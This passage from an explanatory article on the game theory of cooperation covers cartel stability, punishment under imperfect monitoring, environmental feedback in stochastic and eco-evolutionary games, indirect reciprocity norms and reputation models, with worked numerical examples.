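Even a small chance of renewal can stop cooperation from unravelling. If the contract might be renewed for an open-ended period with a γ of 0.9, cooperation after renewal is worth 20. A 5% chance of 20 is worth 1, which equals the temptation in the last round of the old contract, so any higher chance is enough, provided each agent is confident that the other plays grim. For the same reason, Bendor and colleagues note that an employer who wants teams to cooperate should reshuffle them at random times, not on a fixed date.

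Agents may also ignore small gains that the theory assumes they would pursue. Over a hundred rounds with a partner who plays grim, an agent that values all rounds equally earns 200 by always cooperating and 201 by defecting in the last round. The economist Roy Radner showed that agents who ignore such small gains can cooperate in long games with a known end, a result mentioned in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* (Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, 1986). So a distant end date may do little harm to cooperation at first, although an agent that cares about small gains would still defect early if it expected its partner to do so.

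### Punishment when nobody cheated

Rotemberg and Saloner's firms can observe everything relevant, but Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm chooses its output and then learns only the market price. The price falls if another firm secretly overproduces, but also if demand is weak, and the firms cannot observe demand directly.

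The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all start a price war by raising output to the level they would choose without an agreement. The price war lasts for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and then the firms return to cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of punishment, the extra risk cancels the extra profit and no firm overproduces. Price wars still happen occasionally, because weak demand can also push the price below the trigger.

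The firms start a price war when prices fall, even though they know that nobody has cheated. Each can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so a low price must mean weak demand. But if they ignored low prices, overproducing would no longer be risky and every firm would start doing it. Once a price war has begun, a firm that limited its output while the others didn't would only lose money.

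The same thing can happen in the donation game. Suppose that the buyer and supplier cannot see each other's moves and rely on a monthly audit. The audit always raises an alarm if either agent has defected, but with probability e it also raises one when both have cooperated. After an alarm, both defect for T rounds, ignoring the audits, and then start again. The value of this arrangement, V, satisfies

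V = (b − c) + γ(1 − e)V + eγ^(T+1)V,

because after each round of cooperation the agents either carry on or, following a false alarm, resume T rounds later. Defecting makes an alarm certain, so it saves c but loses γ(1 − e)(1 − γ^T)V. The table gives the shortest punishment that deters defection when b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| False alarms (e) | Shortest punishment (T) | Share of rounds spent punishing | Average payoff per round |
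|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 round | 0% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1 round | 9% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 1 round | 17% | 1.67 |
| 40% | 2 rounds | 44% | 1.11 |

Neither agent ever defects when it is supposed to cooperate, so all of the lost payoff comes from punishing innocent partners. If the false alarm rate rises from 20% to 40%, undeserved punishments become more frequent, and they must also last longer because a one-round punishment no longer deters defection. Longer punishments can also be necessary when an audit misses real defections. With false alarms at 10%, an audit that catches only half of all defections makes a two-round punishment necessary.

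### Booms and slumps in real cartels

These two models seem to disagree about when cooperation fails, as Domowitz and colleagues explain, so economists have often tested them against each other.

| | Rotemberg and Saloner | Green and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| What firms know about demand | They see it before they act | They can only guess it from the price |
| When cooperation weakens | When demand is high | After an unexpected fall in demand |
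| What happens to prices | Profit margins shrink in booms | Prices rise and fall with demand, with occasional sharp drops |

The models rest on different assumptions about what firms can see, so both could be right in different markets. A laboratory experiment by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder, reported in Levenstein and Suslow's study of US cartels, supports the idea that visibility matters. Slumps that the players could see had little effect on their ability to collude, but slumps they could not see undermined it.

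Much of the evidence from real markets comes from one cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which set rates for rail freight from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. It was legal at the time and left detailed weekly records. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used them to test whether the railways switched between collusion and competition. Price wars took up about 28% of the 328 weeks, according to *Dynamic Competition*, Ellison's lecture slides reviewing this research.

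Rotemberg and Saloner argue that the railways' price wars came in booms. The worst were in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railways carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat a year, compared with 2.2 to 4.1 million in the other four years. Price wars attract customers, so the heavy traffic could have been a result of the wars. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore looked at how long ice kept ships off the Great Lakes, since shippers then had to use the railways. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. The closures in 1883 and 1884 were equally long, but only 1884 had a price war. They attribute the difference to a grain harvest that was 12% smaller in 1883. This explanation is plausible, but with only seven years of data, many others could fit too.

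Weekly data modestly favour the other model, Green and Porter's. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found that price wars tended to follow unexpectedly low demand or an unusually large market share for one railway. The statistical evidence was marginal, however, and these triggers seemed too weak to have deterred cheating. Ellison found little sign that booms caused price wars, but some evidence of secret price cuts, which neither model allows for in equilibrium. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, also concluded that unexpected shocks in the grain market, rather than the ordinary cycle of demand, set off the cartel's unstable periods.

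The railways could foresee one drop in demand every year, when the ice on the lakes melted and ships began to compete with them again. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks left until the lakes opened helped explain when the cartel cut its official rate. This fits the idea that when firms expect lower profits from cooperating, they have less to lose by cheating, so the cartel can sustain only a lower price.

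Outside the railways, cement is one of the better examples supporting Rotemberg and Saloner's argument that collusion weakens in booms. Between 1947 and 1981, the price of cement relative to other goods tended to fall when the US economy grew faster, although economists had cited cement as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions. The relative price rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958 and fell in the recoveries that followed. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that the cement figures leave out other influences on price, such as the industry's capacity. American carmakers also seem to have competed hard in 1955, a boom year, and colluded in the slower years on either side.

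Domowitz and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 57 concentrated manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1981. In the 39 with high profit margins, prices tended to fall relative to their usual trend when the economy was busy, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect, but the movements were small. They found little sign of price wars in booms or slumps. They calculated that switching from monopoly pricing to ordinary competition among a few firms could cut prices by about 40%, but only two of the 39 industries ever had a relative fall of more than 20% in a year. Annual data could hide short price wars, though short ones would do little to deter undercutting.

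Surveys of many cartels show no simple pattern either. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes a study in which US export cartels were more likely to end in slumps their members could anticipate, but no more likely to end in unexpected ones. This fits neither model well. German cartels before the First World War survived recessions, but their more successful members tired of the restrictions when business recovered. Another study found that departures from the trend in demand contributed more to cartel breakups than industry structure did. In the 2015 data on US cartels, the business cycle had no detectable effect on breakup.

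Some cartels fail in slumps that everyone can see. Bernhardt and Rastad note that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had its two largest production wars in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low. They explain this with a model in which each member has fixed costs to cover and values extra income more when it is poor. In a deep slump, cheating brings in less money, but a member that can barely pay its bills needs that money badly. In a boom, cheating brings in more. Cooperation can therefore be hardest at both extremes and easiest in between. This result needs both assumptions, because without fixed costs the temptation to cheat rises steadily with demand, even if members value extra income more when they are poor.

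On balance, unexpected changes seem to do more harm than foreseeable ones. Levenstein and Suslow's survey suggests this is because successful cartels build organisations that adjust the agreement as conditions change. American sugar refiners, for example, met every week to adapt their rules to shifts in demand and new ways of cheating.

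## What if the agents' own behaviour changes the environment?

Agents cause some changes in their environment themselves, unlike the railways, which could not stop the ice on the Great Lakes from melting. Fishing crews that catch too many fish this year, for example, find fewer next year. Game theorists model such cases as stochastic games, which are repeated games whose payoffs depend on a state that can change through chance and the players' actions. Defecting can hurt the defector even if the partner never retaliates, because it can make the next round worth less to everyone.

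### A rich state and a poor state

Suppose the buyer and supplier share a database of stock levels and delivery dates. Cooperating still costs c, but now includes keeping the records accurate. If both cooperate this month, the database will be reliable next month, and cooperating then will give the partner a benefit b_A. If either defects, the records become unreliable, and next month the same effort gives the partner only b_B. The database recovers once both cooperate for a month. Geng and colleagues analyse this game for agents who see the state of the environment but not each other's past moves, and find two cooperative equilibria.

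In one, both agents cooperate in the rich state and defect in the poor one. After a defection, the state turns poor and stays poor, because only mutual cooperation could repair the database and both agents now defect. Each agent therefore faces the same choice as against a partner who plays grim, with b_A in place of b, and cooperating is better when

γ > c/b_A.

The poor state is a permanent record that someone defected. Nobody cooperates in the poor state, so the size of b_B makes no difference.

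In the other equilibrium, both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects in the rich state gets b_A now and b_B − c next month, while the pair repairs the database, and then everything is as before. If it had cooperated, it would have had b_A − c twice. Cooperating is better when

(b_A − c) + γ(b_A − c) > b_A + γ(b_B − c),

which simplifies to γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

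In the poor state, defecting saves c and delays the recovery by a month, so the condition is the same. With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, agents can cooperate in the rich state alone if γ is above 1/3, but they need γ above 2/3 to cooperate in both states.

| Benefit in the poor state (b_B) | Cost of one poor month (b_A − b_B) | γ needed to cooperate in both states |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | above 0.56 |
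| 1.5 | 1.5 | above 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | above 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | no γ is enough |

The last row shows how an attempt to help the agents can backfire. Suppose a software company sells the pair a backup that raises b_B from 1.5 to 2.5. A defector then saves 1 today and loses only 0.5 next month, so even perfectly patient agents would defect. The backup makes cooperation in the poor state more valuable, but it also removes the reason to cooperate there. If the pair stop cooperating, they get 0 whatever b_B is, so the backup is worth nothing to them.

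Even when the damage is cushioned, agents with a γ above 1/3 can still cooperate in the rich state under the threat of a permanent breakdown. Agents who remember each other's moves can also still cooperate by using the strategies for a fixed game.

One accidental defection ends cooperation for good if the agents cooperate only in the rich state, but leads to just one poor month if they cooperate in both states. The second equilibrium is also unusual because the agents cooperate unconditionally. In a game that never changes, an agent that always cooperates gives its partner a reason to exploit it. Here neither agent has to check on the other or retaliate, because a defector makes its own next round worse.

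### Cooperation that neither game supports alone

In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members remember the last round, occasionally try new strategies and otherwise imitate those who earn more. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 in a rich game and 1.2 in a poor one. When the population played only one of these games, little cooperation evolved. When mutual cooperation led to the rich game and any defection led to the poor one, the population moved quickly towards full cooperation.

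The folk theorem already allows very patient agents to cooperate in either game, so the result concerns which strategies spread, rather than what is possible. Win-stay, lose-shift explains much of it. In a fixed game, two very patient agents can sustain this strategy if b is at least 2c. The rich game only just meets this condition, and the poor game does not. When the game changes, a defector gets b_A, then nothing while both defect, then b_B − c while both cooperate in the poor game. Three rounds of cooperation in the rich game would have paid 3(b_A − c), so defecting doesn't pay if

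2b_A − b_B ≥ 2c.

In the simulation, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 2. A defector loses its partner's cooperation for a round and then plays a worse game.

However, good conditions alone do not make agents cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight rules by which the number of cooperators in one round can determine the next game. Under six of them, the population spent more time in the rich game than in the poor one. It cooperated under only two, in which mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one. Which game followed a one-sided defection made no difference, presumably because agents using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round anyway.

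Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection does damage. In a version with four players and five states, the cooperation rate was 90% when any defection immediately brought the worst payoffs, 77% when the damage was gradual, 68% when it was delayed, and 15% when defection did no damage. An intermediate speed of recovery was best for cooperation. Agents need some chance of returning to the rich game, but if recovery is too easy, they have little to fear from losing it.

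### Does it help to know the state?

Agents usually cooperate more when they know the current state of their environment, according to Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. They compared simulated populations of 100 agents in which everyone saw the current state with populations in which nobody did. All the agents remembered the previous round.

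In one game, any defection led to a poor state that lasted one round. Cooperation cost 1 and produced a benefit of 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the poor one. Uninformed agents could rely only on ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, which fails here because the benefit in the good state is less than twice the cost and the environment recovers whatever the agents do. Informed agents could use a stricter version, which defects for an extra round and resumes cooperation only in the poor state. Informed agents mostly cooperated, while uninformed agents mostly defected.

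A small change to the rules reversed the result. When the poor state ended only if at least one agent cooperated, both populations cooperated, but the uninformed one cooperated more. Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift now worked without knowledge of the state. In the informed population, slightly different strategies did almost as well as win-stay, lose-shift and could replace it, and some of these then let defectors invade.

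Information also did harm in some games where recovery was slow and uncertain. When each round of mutual cooperation in the poor state had a 20% chance of restoring the rich state, uninformed agents nearly always played win-stay, lose-shift. Many informed agents adopted a more ambitious version that stops cooperating if mutual cooperation has not yet restored the rich state. A company might give up on a slow repair in the same way.

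Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 games with two states and no chance events. Information about the state made no difference in 21 of them. The database game is one of these if the agents remember both moves, because the moves already reveal the state. In most of the other games, the information increased cooperation. It did substantial harm in only two, and no simple rule predicted which two.

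### Why large groups are different

One defection is certain to damage the environment in a pair, but it may do no noticeable harm in a larger group. Geng and colleagues model this with a public goods game, in which each of k members can contribute c to a pot. The pot is multiplied by r_A in the rich state or r_B in the poor one, then divided equally among all members, including those who didn't contribute. If one member defects, the state turns poor with probability 1/k. It recovers only if everyone cooperates.

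A lone defector in the rich state saves c. It gives up r_A·c/k, its share of what its own payment would have produced, and it risks a poor round that would cost it c(r_A − r_B). Everyone can keep cooperating in both states if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1, the right side is about 4.4, so a group of four can cooperate and a group of five cannot. In a fishery with a thousand boats, a captain who cares a great deal about next year's stock still has almost no influence over it.

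### How cooperation and a resource can rise and fall

For large populations, theorists therefore often use models in which agents don't look ahead. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stochastic games, where the environment jumps between states, from eco-evolutionary games, where it changes continuously. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential eco-evolutionary model. The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each pursue their own interest.

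The model tracks two quantities. One is x, the share of the population that cooperates, for example by limiting its catch. The other is n, the condition of the resource, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, give the equations as

ε · dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x)).

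In the first equation, agents copy whichever behaviour currently has the higher payoff. In the second, cooperators restore the resource and defectors run it down, and θ is the ratio of what one cooperator restores to what one defector destroys. The resource grows when x is above 1/(1 + θ), which is one third if θ is 2. The constant ε sets how fast the resource changes relative to behaviour.

Weitz and colleagues assume that defecting pays more when the resource is full and that cooperating pays more when it is depleted, even for an agent whose partner defects. For example, chasing the last few fish may cost more in fuel than they fetch. If θ is 2, a fishery that starts with an almost empty lake and few cooperators then goes through four phases:

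1. Limiting the catch pays more than overfishing, so more boats do it.
2. Once more than a third of the boats limit their catch, the stock recovers.
3. With plenty of fish, overfishing pays more and spreads, although the lake stays full for a while.
4. Once fewer than a third still limit their catch, the stock falls until the lake is almost empty again.

Cooperation and the resource rise and fall in cycles, one lagging behind the other, because the resource takes time to respond. When overfishing becomes profitable, most boats are still holding back, so the stock keeps growing and so does the temptation to overfish. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) describes the same sequence in a version of the model that follows individual agents.

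### Recovery, cycling or collapse

These swings can die down or continue indefinitely, depending on the payoffs. An agent can gain by making the better move before its partner does (leading) or when its partner already makes it (joining). In a depleted lake, leading means limiting the catch while the partner overfishes. In a full lake, it means overfishing while the partner holds back. Wang and Fu give a condition for persistent cycles that amounts to

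(gain from joining when depleted) × (gain from joining when full) > (gain from leading when depleted) × (gain from leading when full).

Suppose an agent gains 2 by joining a change and 1 by leading one, in either condition. The left side is 4 and the right side is 1, so the fishery cycles. Each change becomes more attractive as it spreads, and overshoots. If joining gains 1 and leading gains 2, agents change course early and the change slows as others follow. With θ = 2, the fishery then settles with a third of the boats cooperating and the lake about 56% full.

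A manager who wants to stop the cycles could therefore reward boats that hold back while the lake is depleted and others are still overfishing. A few cooperators can eventually change conditions for everyone, and in Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz draws the broader lesson that "idealism matters". In the model, though, cooperators don't need to be idealistic, because cooperating in a depleted lake is already the more profitable choice.

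That assumption also keeps the lake from collapsing permanently. As Hilbe and colleagues point out, environmental feedback cannot keep cooperators from dying out if they do worse than defectors in every condition and agents care only about current payoffs. Scarcity can make restraint harder, as with the OPEC members who cheated when they most needed money.

When a full resource rewards cooperation and a depleted one rewards defection, the outcome depends heavily on the starting conditions. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) shows that such a population ends up either with cooperators and a full resource or with defectors and a depleted one. The population is more likely to recover if it starts with more cooperators or a richer resource. After a collapse, a few cooperators cannot reverse the decline because they earn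 less than the defectors around them.

*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) studies the extreme case in which the environment adjusts instantly to the current share of cooperators. Only that share then varies independently, so cycles are impossible. If a healthy environment makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and full degradation reverses the payoffs, the population settles with half its members cooperating, wherever it starts. But if cooperating is always the better choice in a healthy environment, the same reversal makes cooperation collapse when fewer than half cooperate at the start, which would not happen if the environment stayed healthy.

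The speed of the feedback matters in some models but not in others. In Weitz and colleagues' model, whether the cycles persist doesn't depend on this speed, ε. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, found that speed becomes critical if the resource also grows or decays on its own, as fish stocks do. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), in which resources vary from place to place, reports that cycles give way to a steady state once resources update fast enough.

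Cooperation can also return too late to save a shared resource. Wang and Fu describe a model in which a resource that grows very slowly cannot recover from depletion, even when tough punishment makes the population cooperate.

### Networks and the kind of dilemma

In most of these models, every agent can interact with every other agent. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, instead place agents on a network and give each link its own environment. Cooperation tends to enrich a link, which makes defecting on it more profitable. At each step of the simulation, either an agent may copy a neighbour or one agent's links may change state.

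When every agent was linked to every other and only 5% of steps were devoted to the environment, the equations predicted long swings between almost full cooperation and almost full defection. When each agent had only four neighbours, the swings died down and a little over half the population cooperated. When 70% of steps were devoted to the environment, a fully linked population collapsed into defection if no more than a fifth of agents cooperated at the start, and reached full cooperation if at least two fifths did. With ten neighbours each, cooperation grew even when only 1% of agents cooperated at the start. With four, it settled at an intermediate level whatever the starting share. Sparse networks prevented both the swings and the collapse, but could also prevent full cooperation.

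Rewarding mutual cooperation with a better game can make cooperation harder to establish. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the donation game with the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Both benefit if either clears it, and they split the work if both help. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck.

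They calculated how large b must be relative to c for a lone cooperator to have a better than random chance of taking over the population. In the changing game, b is the benefit in the better of two games, whose benefits differ by c. Only mutual cooperation leads to the better game. The results below are for a large network in which one hub is linked to many pairs of agents.

| | Fixed game | Changing game |
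|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Snowdrift game | 1.13 | 1.52 |

The feedback helps in the donation game because it strengthens clusters of cooperators. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, but the feedback penalises pairs in which only one cooperates. The feedback also raised the threshold in a two-player public goods game, although Hilbe and colleagues had found that feedback greatly increased cooperation in theirs. A likely reason is that Hilbe and colleagues' agents can remember the last round and respond to it, while Zhang and colleagues' agents cannot.

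### What the models assume about imitation and population size

Apart from the analysis by Geng and colleagues, these models mostly assume that successful behaviour spreads by imitation or reproduction, and that agents do not predict how their actions will affect the resource. Zhang and colleagues derive their thresholds for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who imitates whom, though their simulations showed the same pattern under stronger selection.

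How agents imitate each other can change the result. Weitz and colleagues use the replicator equation, in which a behaviour spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting cycle as running along the boundary of the possible states, so the resource swings between nearly empty and nearly full. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) shows that other imitation rules can produce steady cycles instead. Agents that learn from their own experience may produce different results again. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2020) found that learning increased cooperation in weak dilemmas and reduced it in strong ones.

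The equations also assume an infinitely large population, in which a few cooperators always survive bad times and can start the next recovery. Real populations can lose their last cooperator. When Betz and colleagues simulated 1,000 fully linked agents under the conditions that should have produced the longest swings, every run ended in universal cooperation or universal defection after at most one cycle. The agents then had nobody to imitate who behaved differently. People and companies can think of cooperating again without seeing anyone else do it, so these simulations probably overstate how permanent a collapse would be.

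## Can a good record be relied on when agents change?

A buyer that deals with a different supplier every month cannot withhold future orders to punish cheating, because it would not have placed any. The buyer may still behave well if its next supplier hears how it treated the last one. Game theorists use the term indirect reciprocity for cases where an agent helps one partner and is rewarded by another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls the news about an agent's behavior gossip, whether it comes from the partner or a bystander.

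### What a visible record is worth

Suppose agents play the donation game with a new partner every round. Each agent is labeled "good" after cooperating and "bad" after defecting. An agent learns its partner's label with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. All agents cooperate with partners who seem good and refuse those they know are bad.

An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now and starts the next round with a bad label. With probability q its next partner sees the label and refuses, which costs the agent b. By cooperating in that round the agent regains its good label, and everything is as before. Cooperating is therefore better when γqb > c, or

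γq > c/b.

Geng and colleagues derive this condition for agents that learn from their own payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with a γ of 0.9 cooperates if q is above 0.37, while one with a γ of 0.5 needs q above 0.67. If news spreads less reliably and q falls from 0.5 to 0.35, cooperation ends even among agents with a γ of 0.9, although neither the agents nor the payoffs have changed.

When everyone sees every label, the threshold is c/b, the same as for the grim strategy, even though the punishment lasts only one round. The punishment is severe because the defector receives nothing in that round and still has to give up c to regain its label. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defector keeps c while its partner punishes it.

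The condition takes for granted that reports are true and that a cheat cannot return under a new name.

### Refusing a cheat

It also assumes that agents refuse bad partners, but under this labelling rule, called image scoring, they have no reason to. An agent that refuses a known cheat saves c but gets a bad label and loses γqb on average in the next round, just as it would if it defected against a good partner. So if the agent gains by cooperating with good partners, it gains just as much by cooperating with cheats. Once everyone does so, nobody punishes cheats, and a good label brings no benefit.

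The remedy is to consider the recipient when judging an action. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four norms that do this to different degrees. Under all four, helping a good partner is good and refusing to help one is bad, so the norms differ only in how they classify actions toward bad partners.

| Norm | Agent that helps a bad partner | Agent that refuses a bad partner |
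|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |

Under simple standing and stern judging, self-interested agents will refuse to help a cheat, because refusing saves them c, the amount they would give up by helping, and doesn't harm their own label. Shunning is the harshest norm, because an agent that meets a cheat ends up with a bad label whatever it does.

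Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified. The other six also take the acting agent's own reputation into account. The set is special because, when all information is public, populations that follow one of these norms cooperate fully and no alternative norm can invade them (Murase and Hilbe, 2023, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*). Geng and colleagues find that learning agents can sustain all eight if γ is above c/b and labels are almost always visible. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out every stable norm for populations that make mistakes but share one public verdict on each agent, and the leading eight are among them.

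### When observers disagree

It matters a great deal that agents share the same verdict on each agent's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, in the original analysis, a central authority in effect assigns each reputation and everyone adopts it. Agents who judge for themselves may see different dealings or misread the same one, and their disagreements then spread.

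Suppose a supplier ships good parts, but one buyer's faulty gauge makes them look poor. The buyer later refuses to deal with the supplier and considers this fair. Everyone else sees the buyer refusing a good partner and thinks less of it. When a third firm turns the buyer away, most observers approve, but the buyer sees an unprovoked defection. Because of one faulty gauge, the buyer and most observers now disagree about all three firms.

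How far a dispute spreads depends on the norm. Under stern judging, anything an agent does to a partner whose reputation is disputed divides opinion about the agent, because helping is right only if the partner is good and refusing is right only if the partner is bad. Under simple standing, only refusals divide opinion, since everyone approves of help. Under image scoring, disputes do not spread, because nobody considers the partner's reputation. The leading eight norms do consider it, which fixes the flaw in image scoring but also lets disputes spread.

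*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* describes how wrongly punishing agents can create more bad reputations and eventually lead to general defection. Populations can also split into groups that hardly cooperate with one another, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. That paper's remedy is to grade partners on a scale instead of calling them good or bad, so that a single misread delivery need not get a trusted supplier labelled a cheat.

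Another remedy is to have one observer judge for the whole group. The observer will sometimes be wrong, but everyone will share the same mistaken judgment, so agents will not punish one another for acting on it. Agents must also agree on what a verdict means. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents built on language models cooperated far less when they exchanged ones and zeros without a convention for which meant good.

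### A record as evidence of honesty

The agents so far have all been self-interested, and their labels have recorded only what they did. But buyers often use a record to judge what kind of supplier they are dealing with. Reputation theory calls this hidden disposition the supplier's type. An honest type always ships good parts, whatever it costs, while a strategic type ships them only when doing so is profitable.

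*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses a game that fits the example well. One supplier serves a long series of buyers, each of whom buys once and knows how earlier deliveries turned out. Each buyer chooses between a custom order, which is valuable only if the parts are good, and a safer standard order. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

| | Custom order | Standard order |
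|---|---|---|
| **Good parts** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Poor parts** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier earns 1 more by delivering poor parts, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer prefers the custom order if it thinks good parts are more than 50% likely. So in a single deal with a strategic supplier, the buyer places a standard order and gets poor parts, and each earns 1.

Even a slight chance that the supplier is honest changes this. Suppose buyers initially put that chance at 0.001, and a strategic supplier imitates an honest one. A buyer places a standard order only if it thinks good parts are no more than 50% likely. If good parts then arrive, Bayes' rule at least doubles the belief that the supplier is honest. Nine doublings raise that belief from 0.001 to 0.512, so at most nine buyers can place standard orders. If γ is 0.99, the supplier can therefore count on an average of at least 1.83 a round,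 with each round weighted γ times as much as the one before, even if the first nine orders earn it nothing. This is a simple case of a result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which holds for every equilibrium if the supplier is patient enough.

### Why such a reputation wears out

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study what happens when buyers, unlike those above, cannot tell exactly what the supplier did. For example, suppose good parts pass a public test 90% of the time and poor parts pass it 50% of the time, so a failed test may be bad luck. If the supplier is in fact strategic, then in any equilibrium the buyers' belief that it is honest almost surely falls towards zero over time.

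If buyers respond only to their current belief about the supplier, a strategic supplier must cheat at least some of the time in equilibrium. If it always shipped good parts, it would behave exactly like an honest supplier, so a failed test would not change buyers' belief about its type. Failing a test would then do it no harm, and it would have no reason to keep shipping good parts. Because it sometimes cheats, its test results will gradually reveal that it is strategic.

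Cripps and colleagues prove that more elaborate strategies cannot preserve the reputation either. Once buyers are nearly certain that a supplier is honest, one more result barely changes their belief, so a small lapse does the supplier almost no harm. Suppose the buyers' belief is 0.99 and a strategic supplier begins to cheat on one delivery in ten. Its parts now fail 14% of tests, compared with 10% for an honest supplier. If buyers know that a strategic supplier would cheat at this rate, one failure lowers their belief only to 0.986. But the evidence accumulates, and after about 570 deliveries it is enough, on average, to lower their belief to one half.

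The proof requires that any single test result could come from either kind of delivery, that a long run of results distinguishes the two, and that the supplier's type never changes. The supplier must also have a reputation for something it would not do in a single deal. If buyers see every action exactly, a reputation can last forever, because the first poor delivery exposes the supplier and can permanently end its custom orders.

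Some cooperation can survive the loss of the reputation. The supplier and its buyers eventually behave as they would if everyone knew it was strategic, but the threat of losing custom orders can still keep such a supplier partly honest. With these pass rates, a patient supplier known to be strategic can average anything from 1 to 1.75 a round. The possibility that it is honest at first raises the payoff it can expect to nearly 2 a round, but this advantage fades.

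Fudenberg and Levine's result still holds, because a patient supplier can earn most of its discounted income before it loses its reputation. Buyers who arrive late lose out. Cripps and colleagues point out that buyers may therefore care how early they arrive, and that anyone who studies a relationship may not know how old it is.

### When a new owner may have taken over

Some real reputations do seem to last, so Cripps and colleagues suggested that something must keep renewing people's uncertainty about an agent's type. This would happen if agents could be replaced without others noticing. For example, a customer who has a bad meal at a trusted restaurant may suspect that there is a new chef before concluding that the earlier good meals were flukes.

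Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studied this with governments that either keep taxes low or may confiscate everything households produce. Mailath and Samuelson adapt the model to the supplier, whose buyers again see every delivery exactly. Suppose the owner stays on for the next month with probability 0.95. Otherwise a new owner, who is honest with probability 0.2, takes over, and nobody outside the firm sees the change.

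A poor delivery proves that the owner is strategic. The next delivery can come from an honest owner only if one has just taken over, so the buyers' belief in honesty falls to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. While this belief, μ, is below one half, a strategic owner in equilibrium ships good parts just often enough to make them 50% likely overall. A good delivery then doubles μ, and after allowing for a change of owner the new belief is

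0.95 × 2μ + 0.01 = 1.9μ + 0.01.

| Good deliveries since the last poor one | Belief that the owner is honest | Chance that a strategic owner cheats next | Chance of poor parts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 100% | 49% |
| 6 or more | 0.96 | 100% | 4% |

A single poor delivery at any stage returns the belief to 0.01.

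Four good deliveries make buyers 26 times more confident that the owner is honest, but no more confident that the next delivery will be good. This is because a strategic owner has also become more likely to cheat, which cancels the effect of the owner being more likely to be honest. A strategic owner is certain to cheat after the fifth good delivery, so a sixth good delivery proves that the owner was honest when making it. Buyers' belief that the current owner is honest stays below 1 only because there is a 4% chance that a strategic owner has since taken over.

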